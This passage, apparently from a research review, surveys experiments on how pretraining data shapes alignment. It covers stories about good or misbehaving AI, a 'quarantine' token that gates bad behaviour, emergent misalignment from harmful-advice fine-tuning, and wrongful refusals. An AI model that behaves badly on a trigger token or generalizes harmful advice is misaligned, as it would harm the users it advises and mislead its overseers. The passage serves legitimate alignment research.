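OpenAI found even less effect in a model about the size of o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, another on stories about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither, then gave all three the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the models ranked as expected. In most chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad stories did about equally well, and neither was worse than the third. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, average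 scores did not differ significantly. The later training deliberately included no safety examples, so the experiment shows that the effect of the stories faded during capability training, but it did not test whether the stories would have helped alignment training to generalize.

Training on documents before fine-tuning can also limit how widely a model generalizes harmful behavior learned in fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behave badly only when the token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with the token in every system prompt. When tested without the token, the model had a broad misalignment rate of 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but not the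 documents. Harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

The boundary was imperfect, though, since telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised misalignment to 37%. The method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. Inoculation prompting, which needs no special midtraining, did about as well on broad misalignment and better on harmful advice itself.

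*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that pretraining can affect how broadly a model generalizes from later training, but does not always do so. The study used an artificial world in which each task could be done in a wanted or an unwanted way. The researchers pretrained four models on data with between 32.5% and 100% unwanted examples, gave them all the same alignment training on wanted examples, and then taught them the unwanted behaviour on a single task. The pretraining mixture hardly affected how far the behaviour spread from an easy task, but for a hard task, the spread relative to the local effect rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the unwanted share grew.

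There is much less direct evidence about imposed geometry. Xu and colleagues anchored their robot model's activations only during fine-tuning. Lu, Xu and colleagues came closest to the proposal by adding a contrastive stage before safety training, which led to fewer wrongful refusals than the same safety training alone. But that stage addressed only one narrow distinction, between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

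No known experiment has done the same for a broad trait such as deceit. Emergent misalignment would make a good test. Researchers could pretrain one model with an anchored direction for harmful intent and another without, and give both the same alignment training. They would then fine-tune both on bad financial advice while blocking the anchored direction in the first model and the best direction they can find for harmful intent in the second. If anchoring helps, the first model should stay well behaved on other subjects for longer before it learns a way around the blocked direction.
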